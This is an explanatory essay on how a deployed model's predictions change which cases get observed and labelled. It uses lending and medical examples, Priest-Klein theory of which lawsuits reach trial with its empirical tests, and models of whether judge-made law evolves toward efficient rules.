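# When a Model's Predictions Change Which Cases Exist to Learn From

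## How a deployed model changes its own training data

A predictive model is a formula that estimates the outcome of a case from known facts about it. Its training data are past cases with recorded outcomes. Each case has features, such as an applicant's income or the type of a lawsuit, and a label, which is the outcome the model is meant to predict, such as a repayment, a diagnosis or a judgment. Engineers fit the model by adjusting the formula until its estimates are as close to the labels as possible. Deployment begins when somebody uses the model's estimates for new cases.

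Many decisions are made by applying a cut-off to an estimate. A bank, for example, approves every applicant whose estimated chance of repayment is above the cut-off and rejects the rest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) says that cut-offs are based either on how many people the budget covers or on how much worse one kind of mistake is judged to be than the other. In other settings, the estimate goes to a judge or a doctor, who may ignore it, or directly to the public, as a traffic forecast does.

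Models become less accurate as the world changes, so their owners retrain them on newer data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes this as a closed loop of training, deploying and repeating indefinitely, because the deployed model influences the new data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes the same loop in language models that generate and select text for their own further training. The standard mathematics of machine learning leaves out this loop and assumes that predictions cannot affect the source of the data, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described, and concluded that economic forecasting could not work.

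### Three things a prediction can change

A prediction can change which cases arise. Voice assistants have tended to work less well for people who speak English as a second language. Some of those people stop using the product, so the company collects fewer recordings of their accents, and the next version fits the remaining users even more closely. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give this example and note that the problem is hard to detect because people who leave send no more data. Their paper, *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sorts the loops in 24 earlier papers by the part of the process that a decision feeds back into. Similarly, if someone decides not to sue because of a forecast, there is no lawsuit for later versions of the model to learn from.

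A prediction can also change which cases get a recorded outcome. An employer that screens applicants with a model learns how well the people it hires do the job, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. It still has their applications, but no labels for them. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this problem selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example was bail, where whether a defendant would return to court is observable only if a judge releases them. Medicine already had the term "verification bias" for a closely related problem, the distortion that arises when only some patients get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983.

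A prediction can also change the outcome itself. When a traffic service forecasts a clear road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Other predictions make themselves more likely to come true. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) used the bank example to introduce the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the people or outcomes it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) dates the field to that paper, which first appeared in 2020.

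These effects leave different traces in a data file. People who never applied have no row, and rejected applicants have a row but no label. The borrower charged a punishing interest rate has a complete row with an accurate label, but the label records what happened after the bank acted on its forecast. It is weak evidence of what would have happened at an ordinary rate, even though the file looks normal.

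A deployed model can change its data in several ways at once. Pagan and colleagues observe that a lending decision can affect who applies next time, whose repayment the bank observes and whether the borrower repays, and can also change the borrower's finances or credit score. The data can also shift for reasons unrelated to the model, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies the ordinary situation in which both happen. A model's effect on the world becomes a feedback loop only if the altered data are used to train a later version. For example, a traffic forecast that jams a road creates no feedback loop if the model is never refitted.

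### A thousand disputes

Take 1,000 legal disputes in which plaintiffs would win 600 if every one went to trial. Suppose that 900 settle, and that plaintiffs win 50 of the 100 that reach judgment. A model fitted to the judgments, with nothing else to go on, gives the next plaintiff a 50% chance. The right figure for a plaintiff drawn from the whole thousand is 60%. The difference sits in the settled cases, where plaintiffs would have won 550 of 900, or 61%, and no judgment records that. More data of the same kind would not help. Ten thousand judgments from the same process would only pin the estimate more firmly to 50%. (These numbers are invented, though the model of litigation that George Priest and Benjamin Klein published in 1984 gives reasons to expect a gap between tried and settled disputes.)

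Better features sometimes help. Suppose half of the thousand disputes involve a written contract, and plaintiffs would win 80% of those and 40% of the rest, which gives the same 600 wins. If 25 contract disputes and 75 others go to trial and plaintiffs win at those rates, they win 20 contract cases and 30 others, again 50 out of 100. A model with a feature for whether there is a written contract learns the correct rates, 80% and 40%. Anyone who knows that the two kinds of dispute are equally common can average the two rates to get the overall rate of 60%.

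The repair requires that, within each kind of dispute, the tried cases resemble the settled ones. They will not if defendants settle whenever they hold a damaging e-mail that the file does not show. The repair also requires that some cases of each kind reach trial, a condition called common support, overlap or positivity. Liu and colleagues write it as P(D = d | X = x) ≥ ν > 0, meaning that for people with features x, every possible decision d has at least some minimum probability ν. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, think this is rarely a reasonable assumption where labels are selective. If human decision-makers all find the same decision obvious for a certain kind of case, and that decision keeps the outcome from being observed, that kind of case never gets a label.

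So far, the model has only been trained on a skewed record. The feedback loop starts when lawyers read its forecasts and settle differently because of them.

### Three meanings of "bias"

The skewed record is biased in the sense that the sample does not represent the population. "Bias" can also mean systematic prediction error, where forecasts miss in the same direction on average, as when the model gives plaintiffs 50% and the true figure is 60%. A third meaning is unequal error between groups. If the forecast were right for landlords and 20 points too low for tenants, tenants would have a complaint that can't be seen from the average error alone.

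A representative sample, forecasts that are right on average, and equal treatment of groups do not guarantee one another. In the contract example, contract disputes make up 25 of every 100 trials but 50 of every 100 disputes in the population, and the forecasts for each kind of dispute are exactly right. Forecasts that are 10 points too low for everyone are systematically wrong but treat groups alike. Forecasts that are 10 points too high for one group and 10 points too low for another of equal size have no error on average, but they are wrong for both groups. Many studies measure whether a loop makes the sample less representative, and evidence that it does is not enough to establish that the predictions got worse.

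Labels can be wrong as well as missing. For example, doctors may underdiagnose one group of patients year after year. Mistakes can also be random, and *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) points out that random mistakes raise a model's measured error even where its actual performance has not dropped.

### Compounding and correcting

A retraining loop compounds error when error on the full population grows from one round to the next, and corrects error when it shrinks. The full population is every case the forecast covers, labeled or not, such as all 1,000 disputes.

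Suppose next year brings another 1,000 disputes, of which plaintiffs would again win 600, and the model's owner refits the model on that year's judgments alone. The table shows two invented versions of that second year. Squared error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a plaintiff's win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 60% for every dispute would have a squared error of 0.24 across all 1,000.

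| | Tried | Plaintiffs win | Refitted forecast | Squared error, tried cases | Squared error, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Year two, if forecasts lead more strong claims to settle | 50 | 15 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Year two, if forecasts lead more strong claims to trial | 200 | 110 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.24 |

If the strong claims settle, the loop compounds while appearing to be progress. The company that sells the model would see its error on judgments fall from 0.25 to 0.21 and could truthfully advertise an improvement. The error falls because settlements have removed the hard or embarrassing cases from the record, leaving more lopsided outcomes, which are easier to predict than even ones.

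*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example of this. In a toy version of its example, a lender has two kinds of applicant, one making up 90% of the total and the other 10%, and every applicant would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from zero to a fixed maximum. At θ = 0, the model gives every applicant a 50% chance of repaying. Raising θ raises the estimate for the rare kind and lowers it for the common kind, and the lender accepts anyone with an estimate of at least 50%. The average loss on all applicants is lowest at θ = 0. But at any θ above zero, the lender rejects the common kind, so the only new labels are repayments by the rare kind, which a higher θ fits better. One round of retraining then raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model now gives the common kind a 5% chance of repaying,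 although all of them would repay. The average loss on accepted applicants is 0.05, down from 0.69 at θ = 0, while the average loss on all applicants has risen from 0.69 to 2.75.

Nobody in that example changes their behaviour, so selection causes all of the harm. The example proves that the worst outcome is possible, using a model too restricted to express the truth, but it doesn't show how often real lenders come close to that outcome.

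Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, produced a similar split with real medical images. They chose chest X-rays so that every enlarged heart came from a front-to-back picture and every normal heart from a back-to-front one. Training went smoothly, and the model scored 97.9% on other images with the same pairing. When the researchers swapped the pairing, accuracy fell to about 40%, although all the disease labels were correct. The model's predictions did not affect the training data in this experiment, but they did in another from the same paper. The researchers changed labels for one class of everyday photographs according to the model's current guesses, often marking right answers wrong and confirming wrong ones. Training loss rose briefly and then fell, and accuracy on that class ended between 23% and 50% on average, depending on how long the relabeling lasted. Because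 the researchers introduced both distortions deliberately, the results are evidence that loss can fall while a model learns the wrong thing, but they don't show how common the problem is.

The usual safeguard is to test a model on cases held back from training, but this gives little protection if the same process selected them and the training cases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

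Feedback loops can also correct a model's errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, recommending one item to anyone whose predicted interest passed a cut-off. In one run, users who got no recommendation left and were replaced by new users drawn from the two groups in proportion to their current shares. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In another run, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new data on what users actually liked eliminated the error. The direction of each result follows from the rules the researchers chose. The runs differ in whether the platform keeps receiving accurate information about the people it misjudges.

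A model can stop changing under retraining and still be wrong. Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which repeated retraining approaches a stable point, a model that is already the best fit to the data it produces, so refitting leaves it unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that appear there never contradict the model. A 30% forecast that kept producing a 30% win rate at trial would be stable even though it was wrong by 30 points.

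Solving this problem requires labels from cases the model would have excluded from the data. Exploration obtains them by deciding some cases against the model's recommendation, or regardless of it. Valdrighi and colleagues found that they still needed some exploration. Their method for limiting the damage from missing labels requires an estimate of how quickly repayment rates change between similar applicants. Accepted loans alone cannot provide that estimate under a fixed cut-off, so in one experiment they used a small set of applicants accepted at random.

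## Civil lawsuits: why cases that reach judgment are not typical

In a civil lawsuit, one party (the plaintiff) asks a court to make another (the defendant) pay for a harm or a broken promise. Most claims end without a court decision, because the two sides settle (the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the claim) or the plaintiff gives up. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) covers 292,689 claims for injury, death or property damage that lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx closed between 2004 and 2013. About 84% settled, plaintiffs abandoned 13%, and courts decided 1.3%.

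A lawyer or computer program that learns only from judgments learns from that 1.3%. How much this matters depends on how the decided cases differ from the rest. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, offered the first influential theory of the difference, a small mathematical model of when two people who disagree about a case fail to settle it.

### Disputes on a line

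The model places every dispute at a point on a line, y, which represents the facts. In a car crash case, for example, y is larger the more carelessly the defendant drove. The legal standard is another point on the line, L. If y is above L, the plaintiff would win at trial, and otherwise the defendant would. Trials in the model involve no luck, so the only uncertainty is beforehand, when the parties know L but can only estimate y.

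The plaintiff's estimate is y + ε_p and the defendant's is y + ε_d. The errors ε_p and ε_d are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero, with standard deviation σ, the typical size of an error. Each side then calculates the chance that the plaintiff would win, which is P_p for the plaintiff and P_d for the defendant. A plaintiff whose estimate equals the standard L puts the chance at 50%, since the true y is as likely to be above L as below it.

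The rest is money. J is the damages that a winning plaintiff would receive. C is what the two sides together would spend on a trial, and S is what they would together spend on settling. They go to trial if

P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

and settle otherwise. The left side is how much more optimistic the plaintiff is than the defendant about the plaintiff's chances. The right side is what the two of them would save by settling, as a share of the damages.

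Suppose the damages are $90,000, a trial would cost each side $20,000, and a settlement would cost each side $5,000. Settling then saves the two sides $30,000 in total, or one third of the damages, which is the ratio Priest and Klein used in their simulations. A plaintiff who sees a 70% chance of winning expects $43,000 from a trial after costs, and so needs a settlement of at least $48,000 to match that after settlement costs. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 50% expects a trial to cost $65,000, including damages, and will pay up to $60,000 to settle. Any sum from $48,000 to $60,000 suits both. If the plaintiff's estimate were 90%, the minimum would rise to $66,000, more than the defendant would pay, and the case would go to trial. In symbols, the plaintiff's minimum is P_p J − C_p + S_p and the defendant's maximum is P_d J + C_d − S_d, where the subscripts mark each side's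 own estimate and costs. The rule above is the condition that the minimum exceeds the maximum.

In the early 1970s, William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould worked out the rule that two sides settle if some sum suits both and go to trial if none does. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, point out that the first half of the rule is less secure, because hard bargainers may fail to agree even when such a sum exists. Priest and Klein assumed that they would always agree.

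### Why close cases go to trial

The line that Priest and Klein added matters because the same disagreement about the facts can produce a large disagreement about the odds or hardly any, depending on where the case falls on it. Klerman and Lee illustrate this with two cases in which the defendant's estimate of y is one standard deviation below the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly at the standard, the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%. That gap of 34 points is just enough for a trial when the threshold is one third. If the plaintiff's estimate is instead two standard deviations below the standard, the plaintiff puts the chance at 2.2% and the defendant puts it at 0.1%. Both sides can tell that the claim is nearly hopeless, and they settle because their estimates are only about 2 points apart. They also settle when the case is far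 above the standard, where both expect the plaintiff to win.

Even a case exactly on the standard usually settles. In such a case, each side's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. The case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 33⅓ percentage points above the defendant's, which happens 2 times in 9.

A case's chance of going to trial depends only on z = (y − L)/σ, its distance from the standard L in units of the typical error σ. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved this in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, along with several results that Priest and Klein had supported only with graphs and simulations. Each side judges its odds by how many σ its estimate lies from L, so doubling every distance and every error would leave those odds unchanged. Cases at z and −z have the same chance of trial, because every pair of errors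 that sends the case at z to trial has an equally likely mirror image that sends the case at −z to trial. The mirror image swaps the two parties' errors and reverses their signs.

Nearly all trials come from a band around the standard, L, and the band narrows in proportion to σ as the errors shrink. If disputes near the standard are evenly spread, halving σ halves the number of disputes in the band and therefore the number of trials. Half of the remaining trials are on each side of L, so plaintiffs win 50% of them, however many hopeless or unanswerable claims lie further out.

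The plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink, even if disputes are not spread evenly around the standard. Suppose that every dispute within one unit of the standard has a 20% chance of trial, that all others settle, and that disputes become steadily less common from left to right, with 600 in the unit below the standard and 400 in the unit above. There are 200 trials, and plaintiffs win 80 of them, or 40%. If the parties' errors halve, the band of disputes that can reach trial shrinks to half a unit on each side, with 275 disputes below the standard and 225 above. There are then 100 trials, and plaintiffs win 45% of them. Halving the errors again gives 50 trials and a win rate of 47.5%.

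Lee and Klerman's general formula for the plaintiff's win rate at trial is

W = ∫₀^∞ Π(z) g(L + σz) dz ÷ ∫₋∞^∞ Π(z) g(L + σz) dz

where Π(z) is the chance of trial and g is how densely disputes lie at a given point. As σ approaches zero, g(L + σz) approaches g(L) for every z. The same constant then appears above and below the line and cancels, and the symmetry of Π leaves one half. The result requires g to be continuous and above zero at the standard. At σ = 0 there would be no trials at all, so the 50% describes where the win rate is heading as both sides become more accurate, whether through experience or through forecasting software.

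This means that adding features may not correct a model trained on judgments. In the earlier example of a thousand disputes, a feature for written contracts was enough for the model to learn the right rates, 80% and 40%. Near Priest and Klein's limit, plaintiffs would win about half of tried cases with or without a contract. A model fitted to those cases would give every plaintiff about a 50% chance of winning, as though contracts made no difference.

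### Five claims

Klerman and Lee identify five claims in Priest and Klein's article, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Readers have often reduced the article to "plaintiffs win half of trials".

| Hypothesis | Claim | Does it follow from the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Tried disputes are not a random sample of all disputes | Yes |
| Fifty-percent limit | With equal stakes, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% as both sides' errors shrink | Yes |
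| Fifty-percent bias | With equal stakes, the win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | Yes if errors are small, otherwise only for some distributions of disputes |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Yes, in the limit |
| No inferences | The win rate at trial reveals nothing about the law or the people applying it | Only in the limit |

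The two sides have unequal stakes when a judgment affects more than the payment. A manufacturer that loses a product liability case may also lose customers and face further suits. It will pay extra to settle a case it will probably lose and go to trial only when it is confident of winning, so plaintiffs win fewer than half of the trials. In patent cases the plaintiff can have more at stake, because a ruling that the patent is invalid would bar claims against every other infringer. Lee and Klerman show that with a threshold of one third, a plaintiff who stands to gain at least four thirds of what the defendant would lose wins every trial in the limit.

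The limit's usefulness depends on how close real courts are to it. Priest and Klein thought they were very close, because about 1% of American cases went to trial and they inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges dispose of many cases on written motions, without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds, and say that in other countries it is often 20% or lower. They also reject the reasoning behind the threshold of one third, which Priest and Klein based on the share of winnings that American injury lawyers usually charge. A client who pays a third whether or not the case settles saves nothing on legal fees by settling, so the fee doesn't show how large C − S is.

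Away from the limit, selection is only partial, so a change in the law or in the mix of disputes still changes the trial win rate, though by less than it would without selection. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue's study of employment discrimination suits, which Klerman and Lee describe, provides direct evidence. Dismissed workers have more trouble finding new jobs in a recession, so we would expect more of them to sue over weak claims. Siegelman and Donohue found that trial win rates fell in recessions, whereas they would have stayed level if they were unrelated to the underlying disputes.

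### When one side knows more

In Priest and Klein's model, the two parties are equally unsure of the facts. But a surgeon facing a malpractice claim often has a much better idea than the patient of whether something went wrong. In the 1980s, economists built models of lawsuits around this kind of asymmetric information. In the simplest kind, the screening model, the less informed side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

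Suppose half of all defendants were careless and would lose at trial 80% of the time, while the other half were careful and would lose 20% of the time. Each defendant knows which kind they are, but the plaintiff knows only that the split is even. Damages are $100,000 and a trial costs each side $10,000. The plaintiff could demand $30,000, which every defendant would pay, since a trial would cost even a careful one $30,000 on average. Or the plaintiff could demand $90,000, which only the careless would pay. The larger demand brings in $90,000 half the time and otherwise leads to a trial worth an average of $10,000 to the plaintiff after costs. The overall average is $50,000, so the plaintiff demands $90,000. Every careless defendant settles and every careful one goes to trial. Plaintiffs win 20% of these trials, although they would win 50% if every dispute went to trial.

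Cases go to trial here because the informed side is confident, not because they are close. Keith Hylton showed in 1993 that the better-informed side would generally win more often in such a model. Steven Shavell's 1996 paper is titled *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, and the example shows why. If careful defendants would lose 40% of the time instead of 20%, plaintiffs would still demand $90,000 and would win 40% of trials.

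Under both theories, trials are unrepresentative, but the theories differ on which disputes are overrepresented. The difference matters a good deal to anyone estimating the odds from judgments, because a 20% win rate at trial might come from a population in which plaintiffs deserve to win half the time, as in the screening example, or from one in which defendants have more to lose. Someone who has only the judgments cannot tell how far to adjust the estimate, and cannot always tell in which direction.

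### Tests that use win rates

The theories predict different win rates as trials become rare. Waldfogel (1998), in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, explains that if over-optimism causes trials, the win rate should move toward 50%. If private information causes them, it should move toward 0% or 100%, because only the most confident of the informed parties still refuse to settle. He compared American federal cases that ended early with those that ended late and found that win rates converged on 50% as litigation went on.

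Waldfogel's earlier study, *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995), made a similar comparison across judges and types of case. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where only about 10% of cases went to trial, while win rates varied widely where trials were common. Both patterns fit Priest and Klein's model. In a working-paper version (1993), Waldfogel also inferred from the data that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property cases and defendants had more at stake in injury cases.

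Taiwan is a harder test because its courts are far from the limit. *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) analyzed about 477,000 cases, of which only 24% settled. Plaintiffs won at least part of what they asked for in roughly 85% of the cases that judges decided. Chang and Hubbard grouped the cases by court, procedure, subject and year, and found that groups with more settlements had win rates closer to 50%, but the relationship was weak. A settlement rate 10 percentage points higher went with a win rate about 2 points closer to 50%, or about 1 point closer excluding debt collection cases. For claims above $75,000, they found no relationship.

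The drop from 2 points to 1 suggests that defaults explain some of the pattern. Defendants never answer the claim in about 70% of debt cases, so the plaintiff wins by default. A group full of such cases has few settlements and a very high win rate, for reasons unrelated to parties misjudging close cases. Defendants also default in about 17% of the other cases, so defaults may explain part of the remaining 1 point too. Unlike Americans, Taiwanese litigants have no right to search through each other's files before trial, so theories based on private information ought to fit Taiwan better. But Chang and Hubbard found no sign of the drift toward 0% or 100% that those theories imply.

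Studies that check whether plaintiffs win half of trials nearly always find that they do not. In Japanese suits over fatal car crashes, for instance, plaintiffs won 80%. Such results are weak evidence against Priest and Klein, who expected exceptions when stakes are unequal or trials are common. The evidence on stakes is also weak. Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller found that plaintiffs won 3.8% less often where defendants plausibly had more to lose, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

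Any test of this kind is also limited in what it can establish. Gelbach (2016) proved that a generalized version of Priest and Klein's model can produce any win rate, just as Shavell's screening model can, and that it can match nearly any combination of win rates and settlement rates. To conclude anything, researchers have to add assumptions about stakes and information that they usually cannot check. Chang and Hubbard accept this and state their assumptions in advance. A better solution is to find out what would have happened in the cases that settled, which researchers can do with a few unusual records.

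### Records of the cases that settled

Klerman and Lee say that perhaps the best test of whether trials are a random sample of claims is a 2007 study of medical malpractice by David Studdert and Michelle Mello. Studdert and Mello had experts read insurers' files on both settled and tried claims and judge whether a medical error had caused the patient's injury. Of the claims involving an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims without one. If the two kinds of claim were equally common, about 70% of trials would concern treatment in which the experts found no error. A model trained on the verdicts would learn mainly from these cases and would be too pessimistic about patients' claims in general.

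The other direct comparison comes from thirteenth-century England, where victims prosecuted crimes themselves and could settle with the accused. From 1239, royal judges began sending defendants to trial even after a settlement. They didn't need the victim's help because jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts already. In a case from 1247, John son of Benedict had settled with Ivo Quarel and declined to prosecute him. The jurors reported the settlement, but they also reported that Ivo had struck John with a hatchet, tied him up and had him jailed as a thief. Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

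*The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* (Klerman, 2012) covers 240 such prosecutions from 1239 to 1263 for which the record shows both the verdict and whether the victim settled, dropped the case or pursued it to trial. Juries found the defendant guilty as charged in 82% of the 60 settled cases but only 37% of the 123 that the victim pursued to trial. (Klerman and Lee's later review swaps these two figures.) In the 57 dropped cases, juries found 74% of defendants innocent. The rate of full guilt was 52% across the settled and contested cases together, but a reader who saw only the contested trials would have put it at 37%.

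People kept settling partly because they did not know about the new policy. Judges toured each county only every few years, so the news took about a decade to spread, and even then judges obtained verdicts in only about 60% of the cases that victims did not pursue. This leaves another 68 settled cases without a recorded verdict, and for 100 more cases the record does not show whether the victim settled or gave up. The gap between settled and contested cases would remain even if many of the missing verdicts were something short of guilty as charged, and the settled figure would fall to 38% only if all 68 were. Jurors may also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt, which would inflate the 82%.

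Neither study can show which theory is right. Doctors and accused criminals both had more to lose than their opponents stood to gain, since a doctor's reputation was at risk and criminal fines went to the king. Both also knew more than their opponents about what they had done. The theory of unequal stakes and the theory of private information both predict that such defendants will settle weak cases and take strong ones to trial.

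The New York claims are the main evidence on the other side. When a claim ends there, lawyers who work for a share of the winnings must file a statement with the court that includes the amount of any settlement, which is normally secret. Plaintiffs won 29% of the cases that courts decided. The average judgment, with losses counted as zero, was $92,534, and the average settlement was $89,168. If defendants were settling their weak cases and fighting their strong ones, the average settlement should have been clearly larger than the average judgment.

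Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, built a model that predicts this near-equality. Both sides agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning, p, but misjudge the damages, J, by some percentage. Each side's trial costs are a fixed fraction, γ, of the damages it expects. They settle if (p − γ)J(1 + ε_p) is no more than (p + γ)J(1 + ε_d), where ε_p and ε_d are now percentage errors. J cancels, so in this model a $10,000 claim is as likely to go to trial as a $1 million one, and trials are a random sample of disputes.

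The data fit this model, but they also fit the older ones with some adjustment. Perhaps plaintiffs were better informed in some cases and defendants in others, and the two effects canceled out. Perhaps valuable claims settled more often, but defendants bargained better and held settlements down. Leandra Lederman's study of tax disputes found that larger ones were more likely to go to trial, so even if claim size didn't affect which New York cases settled, it does matter in some other kinds of dispute. New York's records also show what a settled claim was worth to the parties, but not who would have won. A $30,000 settlement might be a compromise over a weak claim for $300,000 or a strong one for $40,000. Whether a case settled could therefore depend on fault in New York, as it did in the malpractice files, without this showing up in the averages. A model trained on New York judgments might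 predict the average payment fairly well and still be wrong about who was at fault.

It would do worse if it had to cover abandoned claims, which outnumber judgments there by ten to one. Helland and colleagues reasonably leave them out because theories of settlement are not about abandoned claims. But an injured person deciding whether to hire a lawyer needs to count them. Counting each abandoned claim as a payment of zero lowers the average payment for claims that ended out of court from about $89,000 to about $77,000.

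Selection also begins before a case is filed. Eisenberg and Farber argued in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) that people differ more than companies do in how costly or unpleasant they find a lawsuit, and that those who mind least are the most likely to sue. In more than 200,000 federal cases, individual plaintiffs did go to trial more often than corporate plaintiffs, and they won less often. People with similar grievances who found suing too costly or unpleasant are missing from the federal data, and those who never hired a lawyer are also missing from the New York data.

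## Judge-made law: what courts learn from the disputes brought to them

Judges also learn only from the disputes that reach them. In the United States, England and other common-law countries, judges rather than legislatures have made much of the law of accidents, contracts and property. An appeal court decides a dispute, explains why in a written opinion, and so creates a precedent, a rule that later courts are supposed to follow. A legislature can choose a question to investigate, but judges have to wait until somebody brings them a case that raises it.

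A court therefore resembles a model that is being retrained. Judges learn something from each case about how a rule works in practice. They may adjust the rule, people change their behavior in response, and different disputes follow. Legal economists have argued since the 1970s about whether this loop improves the law. They mostly call a rule efficient if it minimizes the total cost of the accidents, precautions and lawsuits it leads to. Richard Posner began the argument in 1973 by claiming that common-law rules tend to be efficient, largely because judges aim for efficiency. Others looked for a process that would produce efficient rules even if judges did not aim for them.

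### Why bad rules might wear out

In 1977, Paul Rubin and George Priest separately argued that people litigate inefficient rules more often than efficient ones, so courts get more chances to overturn the inefficient ones. Even judges who decided at random would then overturn more inefficient rules than efficient ones.

Rubin's version concerns parties who expect to face the same rule again. For example, a railroad and a growers' association might be in a dispute that will recur many times. A trial would cost the two sides $40,000 in total and has a 30% chance of overturning the current rule. If the rule is inefficient, overturning it might save the railroad $500,000 in later disputes and cost the growers $300,000. Their combined gain would be $200,000, and a 30% chance of that is worth $60,000, which is more than the trial costs, so no settlement suits both of them. If the rule is efficient,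 overturning it would cost them more in total than it saved, so they settle and the rule stays in place.

The argument fails if only one side cares about later disputes. Suppose the railroad faces a single farmer who will never sue again. Overturning an efficient rule would save the railroad $300,000 and cost other farmers $500,000. The chance of overturning the rule is worth $90,000 to the railroad, and this farmer has no reason to count the other farmers' losses, so the case goes to trial anyway. Jack Hirshleifer argued more generally in 1982 that the law may come to favor whichever side is better at organizing and paying for lawsuits, whether or not the result is efficient.

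Priest's version does not need repeat players, because bad rules lead to larger losses, which raise the stakes of each dispute. In the Priest-Klein model, doubling the damages halves the disagreement needed for a trial, if costs stay the same. But William Landes and Posner objected in 1979 that a party who attacks a bad precedent and loses may leave it more firmly established. Rubin (1998), in *Judge Made Law*, conceded that the models had not explained why the common law would be efficient, though they had drawn attention to the people who bring the cases.

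### Improving a rule case by case

In Robert Cooter, Lewis Kornhauser and David Lane's (1979) model, judges themselves improve the law over time through their decisions. They want an efficient rule but have limited information. In each accident case, a judge might ask whether a little more care would have saved more than it cost, and raise the required standard of care if so.

Judges may not need such good intentions. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) uses the example of an unleashed dog that bites someone. The dog's aggressiveness, a, and the crowdedness of the place, d, are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an efficient rule would make the owner pay whenever a + d is at least 1. The first case concerns only the dog's aggressiveness, so the judge has to set a cut-off on a alone. A cut-off of ½ gives the wrong answer in a quarter of all situations. For example,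 it excuses the owner of a gentle dog that was loose on a playground.

A later judge has to respect that precedent but can distinguish it by making the answer depend on a further fact. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best refinement makes owners of gentle dogs pay where d is at least ¾ and owners of aggressive dogs pay where d is at least ¼. This reduces the share of wrong answers to an eighth. A judge who always sides with owners could use the same technique to abolish liability, which would make half the answers wrong. Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that distinguishing is still beneficial on average, even if judges are extremely biased, because opposite biases tend to cancel out and the additional fact makes the rule more precise.

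Their model takes the mix of dogs and places as given, and the question of location eventually comes up on appeal. A rule could keep that question from coming up if it changed who took which dogs where, or which bites led to lawsuits.

### When the rule selects the evidence

Gillian Hadfield objected in 1992 that judges see a biased sample of possible cases, and that the existing rule helps determine the bias. An invented example shows how this bias could mislead a judge who wants only efficiency.

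Suppose 100 mills sometimes set fire to neighboring farms. Fire damage averages $12,000 a year for a mill without a spark screen and $2,000 for a mill with one. A screen costs $4,000 a year at 80 of the mills but would cost $30,000 at the other 20, which are old buildings. The rule makes a mill pay for fires only if it has no screen. The 80 mills fit screens and the 20 old ones pay damages. Screens and fire damage together cost $720,000 a year, the lowest possible total.

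Every mill that farmers can sue successfully is one of the 20. Judges hear in case after case that a screen would cost $30,000 and prevent $10,000 of damage. If they take those mills as typical, they will drop the requirement. All 100 mills will then go without screens, and the total cost will rise to $1.2 million. Farmers will no longer have a claim against anyone, so judges won't learn from later cases that screens were cheap at the other 80 mills.

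Courts can also fail to learn that a rule is too strict. If they closed every mill without a screen, the 20 old mills would disappear, even if each was worth far more than the $12,000 of damage it caused. No mill would be left as evidence against the rule, just as dissatisfied users of a voice assistant leave no recordings. Hadfield (2006), in *The Quality of Law*, says that rules will generally bias the information courts need in the long run, because they change how much of an activity people engage in. She contrasts litigation with legislative inquiries, which can cover everyone affected.

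Rubin summarizes her argument as showing that judges cannot move toward efficiency even if they want to. The mill example supports a weaker conclusion, that judges cannot find their mistake from the facts about the defendants alone. They go wrong because they assume the defendants are typical, and an expert witness who had surveyed all 100 mills could correct them.

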